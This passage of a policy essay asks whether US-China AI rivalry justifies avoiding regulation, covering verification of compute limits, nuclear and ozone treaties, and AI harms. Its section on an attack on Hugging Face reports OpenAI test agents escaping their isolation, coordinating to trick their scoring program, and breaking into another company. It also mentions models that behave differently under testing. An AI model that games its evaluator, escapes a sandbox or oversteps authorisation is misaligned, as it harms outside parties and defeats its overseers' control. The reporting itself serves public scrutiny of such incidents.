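By early December, it was unclear whether the dialogue or the incident channel was operating. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, although the next exchange was due that month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

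The delay may have more to do with bureaucracy than with bad faith. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that presidents can produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless their agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what they find. Treasury officials and a vice premier who handles trade do not seem well suited to defining a dangerous level of AI capability.

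The talks so far weaken the claim that China refuses to discuss restraint, but they don't show whether China would practise it.

### What an agreement would have to verify

Amodei told the Security Council in September that countries should start with agreements that everyone could accept and then build systems for checking one another's commitments. Such checking is called verification. How hard it would be depends on what the countries promise:

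| Promise | Most useful check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| To report serious incidents | Evidence from victims and investigators | Incidents that stay inside a company |
| Not to train models above a set amount of compute | Chip counts and data-centre inspections | Hidden chips and more efficient methods |
| To test models before release | Shared tests that both sides can run | Models that behave differently during tests |
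| To limit AI's role in AI research | Evaluators inside the companies | Access to trade secrets |
| To keep people in charge of military decisions | Very little | Software that a government can change in minutes |

Chip counts are the most developed idea, because training a frontier model takes so many chips. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice developers get perhaps 40% of that. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip therefore performs

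0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

Reaching 10^26 in that time takes about 32,000 chips. A cheat who had hidden only 3,200 would need almost two and a half years, and would probably end up with an outdated model. Newer chips are several times faster, so inspectors would have to measure computing power as well as count chips.

Inspectors could detect secretly moved chips by checking a random sample. Suppose both governments kept a register of chips and their locations, and a company secretly moved 2% of its chips. An inspector who checked 150 of the company's chips at random would miss this only if all 150 were where the register listed them. The chance of that is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so the inspector would catch the company about 95% of the time.

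This method needs a complete register of chips, which would be hard to compile. Smugglers have already brought many American chips into China, and nobody outside knows exactly how many. China also makes its own chips, so it would have to let foreigners monitor its factories to keep the register complete. Even an accurate count would show only how much computing power a country has, not what it is doing with it.

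Data-centre inspections could help with that. The 32,000 chips in the example would need about 45 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is roughly what 37,000 American homes use. Satellites can detect buildings and power lines on that scale. Inspectors could then visit the site and compare its electricity use and computer logs with what the company had declared.

But training and ordinary use are becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating answers, which looks like serving customers. A company could also spread a training run over several smaller sites. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed limit on compute protects less every year.

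Evaluators inside companies could see much more. They could ask which models employees are using, read records of automated research and test models before release. They are probably the only good way to check a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but they would also be in an ideal position to steal secrets. It is hard to imagine Anthropic giving a Chinese official the access it would give an American evaluator, or DeepSeek giving that access to an American. Evaluators from a neutral country might be more acceptable, although they would still see valuable information. Any evaluators could test only the models they knew about, and researchers have found that some models behave better when they recognise a test.

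Another idea is to build chips that keep a secure record of the calculations they perform. Inspectors could then confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model. The technology isn't ready for use against a determined government, and China would have to trust American-designed chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any.

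Verification only has to expose cheating before the cheat has gained much. If a secret project needed a year to produce a dangerous advantage and inspectors usually found such projects within three months, the other country would usually have at least nine months to respond. The American lead makes imperfect verification easier for Washington to accept, because a country that is six months ahead would still have time to respond if it discovered a violation late. China would have less time, so it has more reason to insist on strict inspections of American companies. It may also fear that any freeze would keep it behind.

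### Earlier agreements between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other even less than the United States and China do today, yet in August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the previous autumn, and radioactive fallout from earlier tests was reaching people everywhere. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow had also set up a hotline, which journalists have in mind as the model when they write about the AI incident channel.

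The negotiators wanted to ban underground tests too. American officials feared they could not distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake using distant instruments, so they asked for at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The two sides therefore excluded underground tests and banned the other kinds, which they could detect from abroad.

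An AI agreement could follow the same approach, starting with very large training runs or public releases and leaving out activities that nobody can check. But a forbidden training run would be harder to detect than a nuclear test in the atmosphere, because it releases nothing that drifts across borders. The 1963 treaty also shows the limits of partial agreements. It greatly reduced fallout, but the arms race continued, and most of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear tests took place after the signing. Similarly, a ban on releasing dangerous AI models could lead companies to continue the work internally.

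The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the strongest precedent for distrusting agreements between rivals. It bans developing or possessing biological weapons but includes no inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it, signed it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

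Defenders of the argument from rivalry could reasonably say that China might cheat in the same way. A data centre, like a biology laboratory, can do both harmless and forbidden work, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The case for an unverified promise to halt frontier AI is therefore very weak. However, large AI projects are easier to find than a weapons laboratory, which can fit in an ordinary building. Frontier AI still needs huge amounts of electricity and chips from a handful of suppliers, at least until better methods reduce the compute it needs.

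The same history offers some support for unilateral restraint. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, and the Soviet programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage. American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Restraint would be riskier with AI if the technology proved as valuable as Bessent believes, since biological weapons have few military uses and AI has many.

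The Montreal Protocol shows how governments can give each other reasons to cooperate. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Poorer members had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 they could get money from a common fund. China joined in 1991. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

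China was also at the centre of the protocol's best-known case of cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Measurements from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to two provinces in eastern China. The Chinese government at first disputed the extent of the problem, but it raided factories and tightened enforcement, and emissions fell sharply. The episode shows that outside monitoring can expose a violation in China and that the government may then act on it. It is only modest evidence about how Beijing would treat its leading AI companies, because the violators seem to have been small manufacturers, not the state.

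The comparison with the Montreal Protocol has limits. Companies could replace the ozone-destroying chemicals at a tolerable cost, and no army depended on making more of them, but a government that gives up a more capable AI model has no equally good substitute. The closest parallel is the protocol's use of trade, since the United States controls chips that China wants. It could offer to sell China more of them if China accepted inspections, and withdraw the offer if inspectors found a violation. The risk is that China would keep the chips it had already received if the agreement collapsed.

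## Harms that do not depend on who leads

The fourth premise of the argument from rivalry is that being overtaken would do more harm than regulation prevents. Whether this is true depends on which harms a national lead protects against. A lead may protect Americans from a foreign government, but an AI system that escapes its developer's control can damage a power grid just as badly whether the developer is in San Francisco or Hangzhou. The best-documented accident of this kind happened at a leading American company.

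### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had left off some of the safeguards used in its public products to see what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Without being told to, they got round both restrictions, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

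OpenAI let three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Because of a mistake in the test, many had received impossible tasks. They worked together on ways to trick the program that scored them and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The effort was pointless even as a way to cheat, because OpenAI's version of the program didn't include the check they were trying to get past.

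One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused over a similar doubt, and then a third posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were responsible. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people leading the company's response to a security problem in early July did not know how significant this behavior was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted this among several warnings that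 the company missed or failed to act on.

The damage was small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and that the agents reached only five datasets of customer content. But Hugging Face is based in New York, so a leading American company's systems had harmed another American company. The American lead over China did not prevent this. It may have made the attack happen sooner, since weaker models would have been less able to carry it out.

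Hugging Face's investigation also complicates the view that an American lead amounts to American security. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Opponents of regulation could cite this as a case of safety measures hindering the victim. Hugging Face says it is not an argument against such measures, and companies could reduce the problem by giving defenders special access.

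The independent investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at a single week and relied on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read much of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and they say that none of the unexplained redactions affected their main conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in influenced some decisions about the text.

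The incident with OpenAI's agents shows that a company can be ahead of its foreign competitors and still fail to control, or even monitor, its own systems. It is not evidence that rivalry with China causes accidents, because OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to flaws in its training and testing.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident in November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents by then. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified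 (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). Amodei agrees that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Bonta's lawsuit partly supports Trump's claim that governments already have power over AI companies, because it relies on general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. But he is using those laws after the attack, and he complains that OpenAI withheld information about other incidents. A duty to report incidents would address that complaint and slow developers very little.

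### How being first affects loss of control

The Hugging Face attack grew out of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by a method its developers did not intend. Older systems mostly took simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. OpenAI says its models have cheated in more complex ways as they have become more capable. A system that could also hide from its developers, copy itself and resist shutdown might do far more damage before anyone stopped it.

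Being first probably makes such accidents more likely when a new ability appears, because the leader has no earlier accident to learn from. A follower can read OpenAI's report and fix the same weaknesses in its own tests. But a company or country that is six months ahead has time to stop and repair its safeguards. A lead therefore reduces the danger only if the leader uses some of that time to improve safety.

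Repairs may also take longer than a company expects. IBTimes UK reports that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped its restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training continued for another two hours.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a warning shot and expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. If that is right, the leading country's own companies will be the main source of this danger for only a short time.

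### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

General-purpose models can give a criminal or terrorist skills that used to take years to learn. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Both accounts come from Anthropic's own investigations, and some security researchers complained that it published too little detail for them to check. The second case is still striking because a rival government's hackers were apparently using one of the best American models.

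An American lead has mixed effects on misuse. The most powerful tools go on sale first in the United States, where criminals can use them too. But an American company that runs its own model can watch for abuse and close accounts, which nobody can do once a model is available to download. American companies would have no such control if the world's best model were an open Chinese one.

Refusing dangerous requests on a closed American model denies criminals that help only for a matter of months, until open models catch up. Defenders can use that time to repair their software.

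Biological weapons are the most serious case. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. There is no public evidence that anyone has used a chatbot to cause a biological attack. If an attack did start an epidemic, the disease would spread regardless of whose model had helped. But a country with better AI might develop a vaccine sooner, so leading could reduce deaths.

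Abiri argues that deregulation removes the safeguards that have kept biological weapons out of most people's hands. He lists model testing, liability and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which checks for the genes of dangerous organisms before a company fills an order. He bases this argument on how the safeguards work rather than on a record of attacks. Still, DNA screening would make misuse harder without delaying any AI model, so competition with China is no reason to oppose it.

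### Jobs, power at home and public information

Employers cut jobs when AI can do the work more cheaply, whichever country the model comes from. The evidence on whether this has started is mixed. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported, using American payroll records, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. The two findings are compatible, since employers can stop hiring beginners without much change to the pay or hours of existing staff.

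A national lead in AI does not protect workers from losing their jobs to it, and may bring the losses sooner if American employers adopt new models first. A lead does bring profits, and tax revenue that the government could use to help people who lose their jobs. A country that fell behind might lose the jobs and have less money to spend on the unemployed. Policies such as retraining and unemployment insurance do not slow AI developers, so rivalry is no reason to avoid these policies.

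A country's lead in AI could worsen the concentration of power at home. Anthropic's warning that AI could let the Chinese Communist Party rule with far fewer helpers applies to any government. Soldiers, police officers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, but AI systems that replaced them might not. The country with the most capable AI would be the first able to replace these people.

The American evidence so far consists of disputes, not seizures of power. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The refusal shows that a private company can check the government, but the check is fragile because the government can turn to a competitor. The company itself also holds a great deal of power without answering to voters. In a post that Common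 Dreams quoted, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein expressed more worry about the people involved than about the software.

American leadership in AI would protect Americans from domination by China, if AI made that possible, but not from domination by other Americans. Some kinds of regulation could also increase the danger from other Americans. A government that decides which companies may release a model could use that power to reward its friends, which is a reason to prefer clear standards and outside auditors to an official's discretion.

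Damage to public information depends least on who leads. AI makes it easier to produce false images and to argue with millions of people individually. In a December 2025 *Science* study of nearly 77,000 British adults, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had people discuss political issues with 19 language models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With suitable training, a small model that anyone can download was about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the best model, and could get a good enough one even if America stayed ahead.

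Abiri favours rules that make companies disclose AI-generated material and record where it came from. China already requires such labels, so an American rule would not be a unilateral sacrifice. But it would bind only companies that obey American law, and a foreign propaganda agency could leave the label off.

### How likely experts think catastrophe is

The break-even test depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, and expert estimates of it vary widely. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 researchers, but it worded the question about extinction differently for different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them were asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.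 Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

Between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the mean estimate from the question about the next 100 years, which was 14.4%.

Estimates depend even more on who is asked. Attendees at a public Harvard University event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to attend. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from AI safety and existential risk groups gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They know the arguments well, but many chose their careers because they already found those arguments convincing.

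Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost zero to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at under 0.01%. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, at 10 to 20%. These people do not all mean the same thing by catastrophe, and all the figures are judgements because there is no record of similar events from which to calculate a rate.

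Forecasters agree more closely about smaller disasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction, for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Such an event would be a serious reason for regulation, but it would be far from the end of humanity.

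Some sceptics dispute both the surveys and the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed its questions about extinction, and cited critics who think speculation about the future distracts people from discrimination, loss of privacy and violations of labour rights. Prescod-Weinstein denies that superintelligence is coming. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in November that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was close to zero. OpenAI's agents attacked his company, so he can't have overlooked the incident, but he also has a commercial interest in reassuring people about open models, which his platform distributes.

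Amodei and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, have interests too, since warnings about AI's power can advertise their products, but they would lose money if governments responded by stopping development. Wang warned in late 2026 that people could lose control of an AI that improved itself. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not promise that Meta would slow down or ask the government to intervene, Common Dreams reported.

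If the sceptics are right, the fourth premise is much easier to defend. The table below applies the break-even test to an imaginary rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe by a fifth and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by three percentage points.

| Chance of catastrophe without the rule | Reduction, in percentage points | Worth having unless a Chinese lead is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (LeCun's upper limit) | 0.002 | more than 1/1,500 as bad as catastrophe |
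| 5% (median of AI researchers) | 1 | more than a third as bad |
| 16.2% (mean of AI researchers) | 3.2 | more than 1.1 times as bad |
| 25% (median of the 59 leaders and thinkers) | 5 | more than 1.7 times as bad |

Someone who shares LeCun's view should oppose this rule unless they think a Chinese lead would do very little harm. Someone who accepts the researchers' mean estimate should support it even if they think a Chinese lead would be as bad as catastrophe. The table probably overstates the rule's benefit, because the survey figures cover AI from every country and one American law is unlikely to remove a fifth of the total risk.

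Doubting that AI will cause human extinction is not a reason to oppose every AI rule. The critics in *Scientific American* want the harms AI already causes to get more attention, including through regulation. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states are suing OpenAI, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT has hurt children and given adults dangerous medical advice. If those claims are true, keeping the United States ahead of China will not help the people affected.

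### When a careless rival makes restraint futile

Those who cite rivalry as a reason to avoid regulation can accept that these harms cross borders and argue that this supports their position. If another country led in AI, it could carelessly cause the accident that American rules were meant to prevent, or cause the damage on purpose, and the harm would reach everyone. On this view, restraint at home would lose the United States its lead without making Americans safer.

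The reply holds for loss of control and for the most dangerous kinds of misuse. It is weak when the harm is concentration of power at home, because a Chinese company's carelessness would not give an American president control of American police. It also does not show that helping unemployed workers is futile.

Even for loss of control, the reply assumes that the danger from China would make up for whatever danger American companies avoided. Invented numbers show when that is true. If American systems have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and Chinese systems independently have a 6% chance, the chance of at least one is

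1 − (0.96 × 0.94) = 9.8%.

Suppose American AI has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and Chinese AI has an independent 6% chance, so the total risk is about 9.8%. An American rule that halves the American risk to 2% lowers the total to 7.9%, even if China changes nothing. If the Chinese risk were 90%, the same rule would lower the total only from 90.4% to 90.2%. Restraint at home does little when a catastrophe from abroad is nearly certain, but it helps when both countries are moderately dangerous.

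The calculation changes if slowing American companies makes Chinese development more dangerous, for instance because less careful companies reach each new ability first. In the example, the rule would stop helping if it raised the Chinese figure from 6% to about 7.9%. A defender of the reply therefore needs evidence of how much a particular rule would increase the danger from China, not just evidence that Chinese developers are careless. If the break-even test already counts that danger as part of what makes a Chinese lead bad, the defender can't count it again as an increase in the chance of catastrophe.

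The argument faces another difficulty if the danger from China is high. If careless Chinese companies will build dangerous systems a few months after American ones do, staying ahead does not stop them. A lead helps only if Americans use those months to prepare, by repairing software, improving monitoring or persuading China to take precautions. In July 2026, OpenAI was ahead of its Chinese competitors, but it took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked another company.

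## How companies and governments weigh profit and rivalry against risk

A lead in AI makes people safer only if companies and governments use some of it for safety, but companies also want revenue, and politicians want economic growth and an advantage over China. Outsiders can infer these motives by comparing what people say publicly with how they vote, what they tell investors, which exports they license and when they give up money. The long campaign to stop American states from regulating AI has left plenty of such evidence.

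### The campaign against state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's main budget bill, which included a clause to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Industry lobbyists argued that the clause would help the US stay ahead of China, but attorneys general from both parties and many Republican governors opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted with the majority.

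Trump revived the idea of a ban on state AI laws in November 2025, writing that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Republican leaders tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order, saying the United States was in "a race with adversaries for supremacy". The order required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

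The administration also opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its main duties resembled those in California's law, which shortened the United States' lead by a few days at most, so fear of losing time to China is a poor explanation for rejecting the bill outright. The White House could reply that each additional state law makes it harder for companies to comply with all of them.

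Fiefia's career didn't suffer, and in June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. He also joined 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, in opposing a House draft that would have frozen state laws for three years. A safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

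Elsewhere the campaign had mixed results. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a lighter law before any court ruled, Broadband Breakfast reported. In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group Matt Schruers heads, had asked him to veto it.

Each new proposal in Congress would have overridden less state law than the one before:

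| Date | Attempt | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Clause in the budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcement | Removed by the Senate |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | In force |
| June 2026 | House draft | Three-year ban on rules for AI development | Replaced by a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it | Still a proposal |
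| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Under revision |

Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not accepted the changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. At a debate on 1 December, Schruers said that the industry wanted one consistent national standard and that overriding state laws was "not really an objective" for its own sake. Fiefia rejected even a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", Keith reported. After a year and a half of attempts, no federal statute overrides the states' AI laws.

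AI companies and their investors have spent money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for a single national rule and warns of Chinese superiority in AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million, though those sums cover every subject they lobbied on.

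CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Since federal taxes take roughly 17% of national income, that revenue implies about $3.3 trillion of extra output over the decade, or close to 1% of everything the country would produce. This is a very large effect to attribute to state laws, and it rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

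### How companies have used the China argument

In March 2025, companies responded to the White House's request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. It also wanted to keep training on copyrighted works, and warned that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws and for room to train on copyrighted material, and complained that Biden's export rules burdened American cloud companies. Meta argued that open models were essential to beating China. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls and for more government capacity to test models for national security risks.

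Each of these requests would have helped the company that made it. Google sells computing services abroad, Meta was then giving its Llama models away, and Anthropic's Chinese competitors need American chips. The companies all cited competition with China but disagreed about what it required, most obviously on export controls. So citing that competition cannot settle a policy question without evidence of what the policy would do.

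Technology companies used the argument well before the dispute over AI safety. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traced its spread through antitrust, privacy and industrial policy. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a reply to any proposal to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 CCIA published a paper arguing that four antitrust bills would threaten national security, partly because they would restrict American companies but not their foreign rivals. Former defence officials then made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

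The argument didn't fit the facts well, because China was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent at the time. It was similarly weak on privacy. Zuckerberg warned that requiring consent for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones, and the US Chamber of Commerce later cited the AI race against a federal privacy bill. Yet China had been passing data protection laws, while the United States had no general federal one. Chinese state surveillance is a separate matter, since a law can restrict companies without restricting the police.

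People also used the same rivalry to ask for public money. According to the AI Now Institute, a government commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, promoted greater state support for AI development. After the commission ended in 2021, Schmidt and its former director founded a private organisation with the same goals, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The rivalry argument therefore served companies as a reason for both less regulation and more subsidy.

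AI Now's history of the argument that geopolitical rivalry justifies avoiding regulation shows who used it and how they gained, but not that it defeated any particular bill. Biden rejected the argument in 2021, when he wrote in his order on competition that tolerating domestic monopolies was not the answer to foreign ones.

### What companies did when safety was costly

A company can promise to put safety first without giving anything up until the promise conflicts with its other goals. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments, to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. It removed that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief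 science officer, told *Time* that stopping would help nobody while competitors went ahead.

Kaplan's reason is the argument from rivalry applied to a single company, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses. If a competitor will build an equally dangerous model next month, a pause by Anthropic prevents little harm. But every company can reason this way about the others, so none of them is bound to pause. The rewritten policy at least restricts this reasoning. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), both the board and an independent trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger from other companies' AI.

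In the same month, Anthropic kept a narrower commitment. It lost federal customers because it refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case and warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

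OpenAI has also given up time and sales. In August it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After an agent got past its restrictions in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

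These delays are better evidence of concern than a pledge would be. But OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked another company and the attack had become public, so it was also protecting its reputation. It had a commercial reason to act too, because few customers would want to buy an agent that ignores the limits they set. Commercial pressure favours safety when customers would notice the fault, but it favours speed when the harm would fall on strangers or come years later.

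Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, before it postponed its next model to January. Amodei says in his November essay that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The Pentagon dispute supports his claim, but the February change is evidence against it, since Anthropic abandoned the commitment that could have cost it the most.

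### What Anthropic told its investors

On 19 November, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to sell stock to the public. The listing and a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The seven founders sold over 23 million shares at $83 each, for about $1.9 billion. They still have a much larger financial interest in the share price, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that their combined stakes were worth nearly $150 billion.

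Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks. It told investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity and that its models might develop faster than it could put adequate safeguards in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

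Companies have a legal reason to disclose risks broadly, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. Anthropic's warnings are therefore weak evidence that it puts safety first, though they make it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't foresee the danger.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). That duty permits a costly delay but includes no rule for when to choose one. In practice, the decision depends on who controls the company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, while the independent trust elects a majority of the board. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus,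 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

This arrangement protects the founders from shareholders who want faster releases, but it also prevents outsiders from forcing the founders to slow down. Sharma notes that outside investors can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of a defined set of votes for a year. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a stake that size could cost well over $100 billion.

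Sharma proposes that AI companies work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost them. Anthropic has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, and most of those agreements are noncancelable, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Spread evenly, that comes to

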